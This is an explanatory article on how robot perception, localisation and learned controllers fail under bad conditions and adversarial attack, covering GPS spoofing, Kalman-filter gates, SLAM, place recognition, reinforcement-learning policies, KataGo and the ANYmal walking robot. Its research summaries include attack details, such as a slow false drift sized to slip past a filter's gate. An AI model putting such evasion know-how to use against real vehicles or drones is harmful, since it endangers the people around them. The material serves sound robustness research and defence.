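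Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable signature. *Navigating Threats* (2024) summarises measurements by Sato and colleagues from the same year, which found that these features make it much harder to insert a chosen shape, but that a new attack could still remove objects without matching the lidar's timing. Hiding a pedestrian from a modern sensor therefore remains a concern, although faking a car has become less plausible.

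Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that strong interference can turn a scan into something close to random noise, and that existing countermeasures did not reliably prevent missed pedestrians. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) stresses that false points require precise aiming and timing, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle, and that cruder interference can usually be detected from a sudden change in the density of points. Both can be right, because software may detect that a scan is unusable and still be unable to recover the pedestrian from it. The car then depends on its other sensors, and the fusion results above give little assurance that a detector will use them well.

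### Distance and motion

A system that relies on one camera must infer distance from cues such as apparent size. If a car is $H$ metres tall and appears $h$ pixels tall, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 1000$, a car 1.5 m tall that fills 50 pixels is 30 m away. If glare hides two of those pixels, the estimate becomes 31.25 m.

That error is small for a driver but large on the KITTI benchmark, which counts a car as found only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the space they cover together. For a car 4 m long, an otherwise perfect box fails if it is more than about 0.7 m too far forward or back. This helps explain why the camera-only detectors scored 7 to 11 on KITTI even with clean images, compared with 78 to 84 for lidar.

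Depth networks use many cues besides size, but damaged images also cause errors in their estimates. An overexposed band in one of Tao and colleagues' images produced a false surface at medium distance. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed images made the depth estimates substantially worse even though the system also used radar.

Errors in position also make forecasts of where other road users will go less accurate. Suppose the software estimates a car's speed from two positions 0.5 seconds apart, and one of them is wrong by 0.2 m. The estimated speed is then wrong by 0.4 metres per second, and a forecast for five seconds ahead is wrong by 2 m, more than half the width of a typical lane. A tracker that uses more frames reduces the error, as long as the errors in those frames aren't all in the same direction.

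A forecast can fail even if every measurement is correct. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts sideways to avoid a pothole. Learned forecasts reflect what drivers usually do, and a drift like this usually precedes a lane change, so the software may predict one and brake. Failing to predict a real lane change is more dangerous. If a driver cuts in without drifting first, the software has no evidence of the manoeuvre until it has begun.

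*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested several driving models in simulated traffic whose movements were chosen to be physically plausible but difficult for the car under test. The models' scores and completion rates fell sharply. Bad forecasts or bad planning could explain the drop, and some of the situations may have been difficult for any driver. Recording the models' forecasts alongside their collisions, and giving human drivers the same scenarios, would help distinguish these explanations.

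## How do robots lose track of where they are?

A robot can correctly identify every object around it and still be wrong about its own position. In 2023, a lunar lander crashed because its software had stopped using a working altimeter.

### Sources of position

A satellite receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from GPS or similar satellites. The travel time multiplied by the speed of light is the distance to the satellite. Signals from four satellites are enough to calculate the receiver's position and the error of its clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 m.

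A robot's inertial sensor, or IMU, needs no outside signal. Software adds up the measured accelerations to get a velocity, then adds up the velocities to get a position. A constant acceleration error $b$ therefore grows into a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after time $t$. With $b = 0.02$ metres per second squared, the position is off by 1 m after ten seconds and by 36 m after a minute.

*Visual odometry* estimates motion from successive camera images. The software picks out *features*, small distinctive spots such as the corner of a stone. It then finds them again in the next image and calculates the camera movement that would explain their shift. Errors accumulate too, because each position estimate builds on the last. *SLAM* (simultaneous localisation and mapping) limits these errors by building a map along the way. When the robot returns to a place on the map, a *loop closure* corrects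 the drift since its last visit.

*Visual place recognition* can detect such a return, or estimate the robot's position by itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network extracts abstract features from the current image, and the software adopts the position of the stored image whose features are most similar. This position estimate doesn't drift, but a wrong match can place the robot anywhere on the map.

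### How a filter weighs prediction against measurement

How far a Kalman filter moves its prediction towards a measurement depends on how uncertain each of them is. Suppose a drone's filter predicts a height of 100 m above the ground. The prediction's error has a variance of $P = 1\ \text{m}^2$, and the altimeter's error has a variance of $R = 3\ \text{m}^2$. For a reading $z$, the new estimate is

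$$100 + K\,(z - 100), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

A reading of 102 m moves the estimate to 100.5 m and reduces its variance to $(1-K)P = 0.75$. If uncertainty about the drone's motion adds 0.25 before the next reading, the variance returns to 1 and the altimeter's weight stays at a quarter.

The difference between reading and prediction has a variance of $P + R = 4$, so its standard deviation is 2 m. Many filters include a *gate* that rejects a reading if this difference is too large, for instance more than three standard deviations. The gate would reject a reading of 110 m, which is five standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only about one correct reading in 1.7 million would be that far off.

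That probability is valid only if the filter's model of the world is right. If the drone has just flown over the edge of a 10 m cliff, 110 m is the correct height, and the gate rejects the next readings as well. Without corrections, the variance grows by 0.25 per step, which widens the gate, so the filter would accept the new height after 29 rejections for a 10 m cliff and after four million for a 3 km cliff.

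The gate can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting false readings. Suppose the drone hovers at 100 m while a false signal rises by 0.5 m per step. At each step, the filter moves its prediction a quarter of the way toward the signal ($K = 0.25$). Ignoring random noise, the gap between signal and prediction settles at $0.5/K = 2$ m. That is only one standard deviation, so the gate accepts every reading. After 100 steps, the estimate is wrong by 48.5 m.

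Any drift of up to 1.5 m per step would pass this gate. A gate at two standard deviations would lower the limit to 1 m but would also reject nearly 5% of the correct readings. It works better to average the differences over 25 steps. The average should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, so a persistent gap of 2 m would stand out. But an attacker could choose a drift of 0.1 m per step, which produces a gap of only 0.4 m.

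### A lander that rejected a correct reading

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander crossed a cliff about 3 km high on the rim of a crater. The measurement differed so much from the software's own estimate that the software treated the altimeter as faulty and excluded its readings from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

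Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the altimeter had worked properly and the rejected readings were correct. SpaceNews identifies the altimeter as a laser rangefinder. The final error was larger than the height of the cliff. The estimate may have drifted further without the altimeter, but ispace does not explain the difference.

The engineers had added the filter to keep the landing stable if the altimeter failed, which was a reasonable concern. The company's second lander probably crashed too, on 5 June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that investigators found a problem with an altitude sensor. A single surprising reading isn't enough to determine whether the sensor has failed or the ground has dropped away. A terrain map could have helped the first lander,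 but the company had moved the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite signals

Satellite signals travel more than 20,000 km and are very weak when they arrive. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. Jamming drowns them in radio noise, so the receiver has no position to report. Spoofing makes the receiver report a false position that may look normal. The airlines' association, IATA, considers spoofing the greater risk because crews find it harder to detect (*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026).

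The best figures on GPS loss come from airliners, whose equipment records losses automatically. In IATA's data, aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 (provisional) in 2025. The receiver often took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference.

Counts based on people's reports have risen faster. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026) gives increases of 67% for jamming and 193% for spoofing between 2023 and 2025. According to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The same source also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.

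Reports are an unreliable measure of the trend, however, because the agency, EASA, lets airlines leave jamming unreported if it had no effect on safety. The count could therefore fall while jamming continues. In Latvia, the air traffic service registered 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). From January to April 2026 it registered 379 cases, 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

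EASA looks for spoofing in flight data by checking whether an aircraft's reported positions imply a physically impossible speed. This check, a kind of gate, detects a sudden jump of many kilometres but would miss a slow drift. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the US aviation regulator had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

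An airliner's navigation systems are less independent than they seem. Hunt describes how a spoofed position can also disturb the aircraft's clocks and weather radar, and trigger an order to pull up when it is at a safe height. Latvia's civil aviation agency says that flights remain safe because aircraft use several navigation systems. The crew can switch off the alarm and navigate by ground beacons. A delivery drone has no crew on board, and if it has no cameras or other independent source of position, its filter has little to compare the false signal with.

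### Interference with inertial sensors

Inexpensive IMUs contain tiny masses that move when the robot accelerates or turns. Strong sound or vibration close to a mass's natural frequency can also move it, and the sensor then reports motion that isn't happening. An attacker could cause this deliberately, but vibration from a drone's own motors and propellers could also cause it. Sampling can make a fast vibration look like slow movement. At 1,000 readings per second, a vibration of 1,001 cycles per second looks the same as rocking at one cycle per second.

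A gate gives little protection against false accelerations from the IMU, because filters such as PX4's use the IMU to make the prediction and the gate checks only the other sensors. A false acceleration shifts the prediction away from the camera's or satellite receiver's correct readings. The gate may then reject those readings and leave the filter relying on the faulty IMU alone. Engineers can mount the IMU on damping material, remove high frequencies before sampling, or install several IMUs that respond to different frequencies.

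### Ingenuity's camera on Mars

NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. It combined an IMU with a camera that pointed at the ground and took 30 pictures per second. The software predicted where known surface features should appear at the moment each picture was taken, and used the difference from where they actually appeared to correct its estimate of the helicopter's position.

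NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost one camera picture about 54 seconds into its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that every later picture carried a wrong timestamp, so the software kept correcting errors that did not exist. The size of the timing error is not public, but at the planned speed of 4 metres per second, the helicopter would travel 13 cm in a thirtieth of a second. It swung back and forth by more than 20 degrees, as happens when a controller acts on old measurements.

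Ingenuity still landed within about 5 m of the intended spot. The engineers had designed the controller to tolerate timing errors, and the swinging stopped when the software began ignoring the camera, as it always did in the last phase of a descent. Excluding a sensor destroyed the lunar lander but helped Ingenuity, because Ingenuity's camera data really were faulty and it needed to fly without them only briefly.

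The last flight, on 18 January 2024, took place above sand ripples with few visible features. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could not find enough of them to track. The designers had intended the system for flat, pebbly ground. In the most likely sequence, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the velocity estimate became wrong, the helicopter touched down while moving sideways at high speed, and the impact on a slope tilted it so abruptly that all four rotor blades broke. Other explanations also fit the data, and SpaceNews reports that steep slopes may have contributed to the navigation errors.

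Both spacecraft navigated largely with conventional software rather than a network trained on data. Their failures matter for learned systems because a learned detector or depth estimator often supplies measurements to the same kind of filter. A gate may catch a large, sudden error in those measurements, but a small, persistent error can pass, as a slow false signal does.

### How thick can the fog get?

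In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) measured how much degradation visual SLAM can withstand. They tested seven SLAM systems on three sets of recordings, one from a car and two from indoor scenes. Where possible, they measured degradation in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour and metres of visibility, rather than abstract severity levels, so that an operator can compare the values with a weather report.

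Their fog formula dims the light from an object at distance $d$ to a fraction

$$t = e^{-3.912\,d/V},$$

where $V$ is the visibility. At $d = V$, 2% of the light remains, and the rest of what the camera records is the grey of the fog.

They used bisection to find the visibility at which the system failed. They first tested visibilities of 10 m and 200 m, counting a run as a failure if the *trajectory error*, the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true paths, exceeded 1.5 m. They then tested the midpoint, kept the half of the range with a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeated this until the range was narrow enough. This took eight trials, compared with 37 for a step-by-step search.

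ORB-SLAM3, a widely used system with hand-designed features, began to fail in fog at night somewhere between 24 m and 21 m of visibility. Its error was 0.304 m at 24 m and 28.255 m at 21 m, about 93 times as large. The images changed far less, since by the formula an object 10 m away keeps 20% of its light at 24 m of visibility and 16% at 21 m. A likely explanation is that the system can't calculate its position with fewer than a minimum number of matched features.

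The exact limit probably doesn't apply to other roads, because it comes from 200 frames of one drive. The figures are also averages of three runs, so a single badly lost run could account for most of the 28 m. Bisection assumes that performance switches from pass to failure only once, but some errors fell again as conditions got worse. The weather was synthetic, and the image generator turned day into night frame by frame, which may have added flicker that a real night would not have.

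Combined conditions often caused much larger errors than single ones. Rain alone, at 200 mm per hour, raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 0.13 m to only 0.17 m. Adding strong motion blur raised it to 0.36 m. The same addition raised the error of GigaSLAM, a newer system with learned components, from 0.27 m to 8.19 m.

In fog at night, however, GigaSLAM's error grew more gradually than ORB-SLAM3's. When visibility fell from 50 m to 20 m, GigaSLAM's error rose from 1.44 m to 3.1 m, while ORB-SLAM3's rose from 0.21 m to 30.3 m. Learning may not be the reason for this difference, since ORB-SLAM3 used two cameras and GigaSLAM only one.

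### Learned and hand-designed features

Hefny and colleagues also compared the features separately. ORB, the type ORB-SLAM3 uses, finds corners by a fixed rule, whereas SuperPoint is a trained network. The table shows the average number of consecutive frames over which the software could follow a feature.

| Condition | Features | Clean | Heavy | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | ORB | 8.2 | 8.1 | failed |
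| Rain | SuperPoint | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Compressed video | ORB | 20.7 | 18.9 | failed |
| Compressed video | SuperPoint | 17.0 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Dirty lens | ORB | 106.2 | 121.9 | 120.7 |
| Dirty lens | SuperPoint | 53.4 | 86.5 | 58.8 |

The software could follow ORB features for longer in clean recordings, but only the learned features could still be matched in the worst rain and compression. The measure can mislead, however. With a dirty lens, the average for ORB rose even though the number of matched features fell from 207 to 115, probably because the dirt hid the weaker ones. A robot also does not always get lost when matching fails. The complete ORB-SLAM3 system still located the car to within 0.17 m in severe rain, although ORB matching had failed at that intensity in the separate test.

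Learned features may also be vulnerable to adversarial noise. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* by attacking GCN-SLAM, which combines learned features with a conventional SLAM program. They had no access to its network, so they generated the noise by using the fast gradient sign method on an ordinary image classifier, then added it to the camera images.

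Moderate alterations to the images made the system lose track of its position in about 76% of frames in one indoor recording. In another, made with small movements around two desks full of objects, it never lost track, however strong the alterations were. In a third recording, altering only 39% of the frames, at moments when the system was already slow to find its position, produced nearly the same average error as altering all of them (0.61 m compared with 0.63 m). Altering the depth images, which record the distance to each point, left the system unable to locate itself in any frame.

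These results do not show that gradient search was responsible, because the study did not test random noise of the same strength. Noise calculated on three different classifiers also had much the same effect. The researchers suggest that noise which differs from frame to frame moves the detected features around, but this explanation would also apply to random noise. The outcomes were also erratic. On a second system, weak noise reduced the share of lost frames in one recording from 52% to 16%, while stronger noise raised it to 97%.

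### Attacks on place recognition

Malone and colleagues tested place recognition by altering the lists of numbers that networks extract from images. Random noise had little effect, because the lists are very long and a random change is unlikely to make one resemble the list for any particular stored place. Copying numbers from another place's stored list did much more damage, particularly in an office, where many corridors already look alike. This attack requires access to the robot's map.

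Altering images by gradient search worked mainly against the network it targeted. That network matched 86% of the original images to within 3 m of the true place, but only 25% of the altered ones. For SALAD, a more recent network, the same alterations lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

In SLAM, a false match can do lasting damage because the program may treat it as a loop closure and distort the whole map to fit. Malone and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a highly textured patch caused false loop closures.

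They also simulated what a robot could gain from detecting attacks. Their robot could drive at two speeds. In each part of the route, each image had a 70% chance of being attacked at one speed and a 10% chance at the other, but the robot was not told which speed was safer. A hypothetical detector caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of clean images. The robot discarded position estimates that triggered an alarm. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer alarms.

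Even such a poor detector can tell the speeds apart. The expected numbers of alarms in ten images are

$$10\,(0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25) = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10\,(0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25) = 3.$$

A detector that is right only half the time would give 5 for both numbers. In the experiment, such a detector did not reduce the position error.

The 75% detector typically halved the average error. For one network in the office, for example, it fell from 0.83 m to 0.42 m. The median hardly changed because most estimates were already accurate. The largest error stayed at 34.67 m because one missed attack was enough to cause it. A robot that also had wheel sensors or an IMU could probably reject a jump that large with a gate, but the experiment used only place recognition.

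The simulated detector also made its mistakes independently from one image to the next. If a real detector missed several attacks in a row, the robot could choose the more dangerous speed because that speed raised fewer alarms.

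## How easily is a learned controller thrown off?

Many legged robots use a learned policy to turn their state estimate into motor commands. The best of these policies rarely fail under random disturbances, but random tests can miss serious weaknesses. One walking policy kept its robot upright in 1,000 random tests, but the robot fell every time under a learned sequence of pushes no stronger than those in the random tests.

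Most such policies come from *reinforcement learning*. A network tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a reward after each one, for instance for moving forward without falling. The training program adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count slightly less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

### False observations of an unchanged world

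Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied what happens if somebody alters a policy's observations but not the world. An ordinary Markov decision process has states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $R$ and probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching a new state $s'$. Their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* adds an adversary that replaces $s$ with a false state $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, usually of nearby states. The policy $\pi$ chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the reward and next state depend on the true state $s$. For example, a car with a GPS error may choose a route that would be safe from its reported position and hit a wall from its actual position.

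For a fixed policy, the expected sum of rewards under the worst possible adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big].$$

The adversary therefore considers both the robot's next reward and the value of the state the robot reaches. Finding the best attack is another reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. A standard training program can solve this problem approximately without access to the policy's weights.

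A policy that is best when it observes the true state can do worse than chance under such an adversary. In a three-state example, the best policy takes one action in the first state and a different one in the other two. The adversary shows the first state as the second, and the other two as the first. The policy then always takes the wrong action and earns nothing, while a random policy still earns something. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no policy without memory is best in every state.

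They did find a limit on the damage. The loss is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D$ is the most that a permitted false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. No loss can exceed $200\,R_{\max}$ anyway, so the limit is informative only if $D$ is below about 1%. It is more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little than as a guarantee.

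### Why can a sequence be worse than the worst single step?

The gentle drone controller from the earlier example shows the difference. Its sensing error is at most 10 cm, and an error to the left changes the steering command as much as one to the right, so an attacker who maximises the change in each command has no reason to prefer either side. But the drone stays within 1 cm of its line if the errors alternate, and ends up 30 cm off if they all point the same way. The deviation can exceed the sensing error because, in that example, it grows by 10% per step without steering. When the drone is 30 cm off, it measures only 20 cm, and the controller corrects 15% of that, or 3 cm, which is just enough to cancel the growth.

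*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on simulated robots. All attacks on a given robot had the same limit on the size of the false readings. The table shows average rewards for a four-legged robot (Ant) and a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah).

| Attack on the observations | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
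| None | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Largest change in action at each step | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Worst estimated long-term effect of each action | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | −872 | −660 |

The attack in the fourth row estimates how much harm a bad action will do if the policy acts normally afterwards. It mostly brought the robots to a standstill. The learned adversary can also plan its own later interventions, and it made the robots run backwards. The researchers reported the best of several settings for these two attacks. This favours the attacks somewhat, but it can't explain such a large gap between them and random noise.

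A controller can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated the best policy exactly and stored it in a table. An adversary that could only misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring square still made the agent step into a trap repeatedly. A policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the damage, because a sequence of observations can reveal a false report that a single observation can't. For Ant, however, a network with memory but ordinary training scored −513 under the strongest attack. Adding training against learned adversaries and a penalty on abrupt changes in action raised the score to 3,765.

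### Pixels in video games

Research on such attacks began with games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to policies that played four Atari games from screen images. They treated the policy's preferred action as the correct label and altered the image to make that action less likely. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more.

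That change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would remove it. The result shows how sensitive the policies were, but nobody could produce this attack by placing something in front of a camera. A version that changed a few pixels by a lot was more damaging, and in Pong it drew a false ball below the real one. Alterations designed using a different policy for the same game also worked, although less well.

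### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested whether an opponent could defeat a policy without tampering with its observations, merely by behaving oddly in front of it, as a pedestrian or another driver could. They used games between simulated humanoid robots. The policies under attack had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for only 20 million and had no access to the weights of the policy it attacked.

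In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary's particular posture mattered, not just its unfamiliarity. The runner had never seen an opponent on the ground, but limp opponents and ones that moved at random were also unfamiliar, and they won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a constant, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games.

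Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training it against both opponents largely avoided this. After either kind of training, a newly trained adversary won at least as often as the original had. It won by tripping the runner, so the extra training had apparently removed the confusion but left a more ordinary physical weakness.

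### Superhuman Go programs

These humanoids were not especially capable, so a stronger policy might have been harder to confuse. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo has no sensors to fool, and the adversary could only make legal moves.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which a fixed rule prevented completely. The second learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo usually predicted its own victory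 with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture.

The adversary played badly by normal standards and lost to human amateurs. Training it to find the weakness took a lot of computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

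KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new KataGo, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another adversary that won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which examined 512 positions per move. This adversary used no ring but got KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly, a trick that worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

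### How ANYmal discounts bad terrain readings

The most relevant test of a learned controller is on a real robot with realistic disturbances, because robots do not usually face an opponent who studies them for weeks. Team CERBERUS won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments, using ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg. The robots used the walking policy from *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022).

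The policy receives 208 measurements of the height of the ground, together with readings from the robot's own body such as its joint positions and its tilt. Terrain measurements can be badly wrong, for instance if a lidar registers the surface of soft snow as solid ground. A network with memory therefore combines all the readings into a preliminary belief $b'_t$ and calculates from it a gate $\alpha_t$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The final belief is

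$$b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t\odot \ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ contains features of the terrain measurements, $g_b$ is a small network and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. When an entry of $\alpha_t$ is close to 0, the corresponding terrain feature adds almost nothing, and the robot walks mainly by feel. During training, the network also has to reconstruct the true terrain from its belief, which teaches it when to trust the measurements.

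The gate applies only to the terrain features. A false estimate of the robot's own tilt does not pass through it.

### A learned attack on a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked this policy through its estimate of orientation, its commands and its feet. Takahiro Miki, Joonho Lee and Marco Hutter had worked on the policy and also took part in the attack. The adversary was another network, which received the same observations as the walking policy and could change three things every 0.02 seconds:

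- the estimated roll, pitch and yaw, by up to 3° each;
- the commanded speed, within 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways, and the commanded turning rate, within 0.5 radians per second;
- the forces on the feet, by up to 15 newtons in each direction, to imitate stumbling and slipping.

None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. Even so, an ordinary learned adversary tends to switch back and forth between extremes, which real estimation errors rarely do. The researchers therefore trained the adversary's weights $\theta$ to maximise

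$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty.$$

The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step on which the robot has not failed. The second, $r^{\text{aux}}_t$, rewards tilting, shaking and excessive motor torques, which gives the adversary intermediate goals before it has caused its first fall. The last term penalises large weights in each layer $i$, which limits how abruptly the attack can react to a change in the robot's state.

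Giving the adversary the reverse of the robot's reward, as in the state-adversarial model, did not work here. The adversary made the robot walk badly, which lowered the robot's reward more than falling over would have, so the outcome with the lowest reward is not necessarily the most dangerous.

### Random tests, human testers and a real robot

The comparison with random testing used a simpler walking policy with no terrain measurements. The researchers applied pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis in four standard ways: constant forces, forces that changed at random, maximum forces in random directions, and short impacts. The robot did not fall in any of 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same force limit, made it fall every time.

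If a robot doesn't fall in 1,000 trials with random pushes, such pushes probably make it fall less than 0.3% of the time, but some sequence of pushes could still make it fall every time. Suppose that a fall requires ten successive pushes, each in the right quarter of all directions. Random pushes would achieve this about once in a million ($4^{10}$) attempts, but an adversary that reacts to the robot's posture can do it on every attempt.

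People did little better than chance at finding the weakness. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each with joysticks to topple the same simulated robot. Three succeeded, and the quickest of them needed four seconds on average. An adversary with similarly limited information and reaction speed needed 1.38 seconds.

When Shi and colleagues attacked the competition policy on the real ANYmal, they used only false orientations and commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces exactly. On flat ground, orientation errors of up to 3° made the robot lose its balance, and a safety stop ended the trial before the robot hit the floor. When they limited the errors to 2°, the attack failed. Both results matched the predictions from simulation.

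The researchers consider the risk of such a failure in normal operation "non-negligible". In their measurements, the robot's orientation estimate was wrong by up to almost 3° on flat indoor ground, and such errors grow on rough or slippery terrain. Within the chosen limits, no adversary could topple the robot with false orientations alone, commands alone or forces alone, but every combination of two succeeded. An accidental fall would therefore require a large estimation error to coincide with unfavourable commands or forces in roughly the right order, which fits the policy's record of rare failures in the field.

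In a simulation of the Unitree A1 quadruped, the attack also worked on a conventional controller that plans with an explicit model of the robot's physics. Replacing the network with a conventional controller would therefore not necessarily remove the problem.

### Attack, repair and attack again

Shi and colleagues then used the attacks to repair the policies. For the simple policy, they first let the adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction. The robot fell, and they trained the policy further with these pushes. A new adversary that could push from both sides made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction that the first adversary could not.

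They had set up this second weakness themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often repairs fail. Another experiment is more informative. The policy's original training had included pushes from the front and back but none directly from the side. The first adversary made the robot fall to the left. After a repair, a second adversary exposed a remaining vulnerability to pushes to the right. A second repair improved the policy's resistance on both sides. Although the robot's body is nearly symmetrical, what the network learned about one side did not carry over to the other.

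The competition policy did better. During its additional training, the researchers replaced random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5° and an operator pushing it. The robot still followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second on every type of terrain tested.

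A failed search for an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a successful one is of vulnerability. KataGo also seemed immune until the adversary had trained for longer. The new adversaries against ANYmal were trained to find the same kinds of failure as before, and each training run tends to settle on a single strategy. Shi and colleagues also did not attack the 208 terrain measurements, although they expect these to be vulnerable too.

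### Legged robots in 2025 and 2026

*Keep on Going* (2025) extends the attack to terrain measurements on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Its adversary can shift or rescale the height map that the robot builds from lidar, and can also interfere with the body readings, the policy's actions and the motors. The adversary has information that the walking policy lacks, and its reward steers it towards moments when the robot is already unsafe. An adversary more powerful than any real disturbance is useful here because the purpose is to train a sturdier policy, but it would give too pessimistic an estimate of everyday risk.

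*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a learned mask to make the attack more selective, and compares it with random noise and gradient methods on a simulated ANYmal robot.

Timing within a stride may also matter. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, points out that a walking robot is less stable while some of its feet are in the air, and that a foot can slip just after it lands. A weaker disturbance could succeed at such a moment. The survey cites the ANYmal attack as evidence. The adversary in that attack received the phase of the robot's gait as one of its inputs, but the experiment did not separate the effect of timing from the effects of the disturbance's direction and size.

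Learning can also make a walking robot steadier. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) adds a learned policy to a conventional controller that can trot on its own. The policy adjusts where the feet land, the timing of the gait and the body's motion. In simulated tests with a fixed set of disturbances, the combination survived 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the conventional controller alone. Better foot placement contributed the most. However, the disturbances did not adapt to the robot, and the simple ANYmal policy had passed tests of that kind without falling.

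## Do large vision-language-action models cope better?

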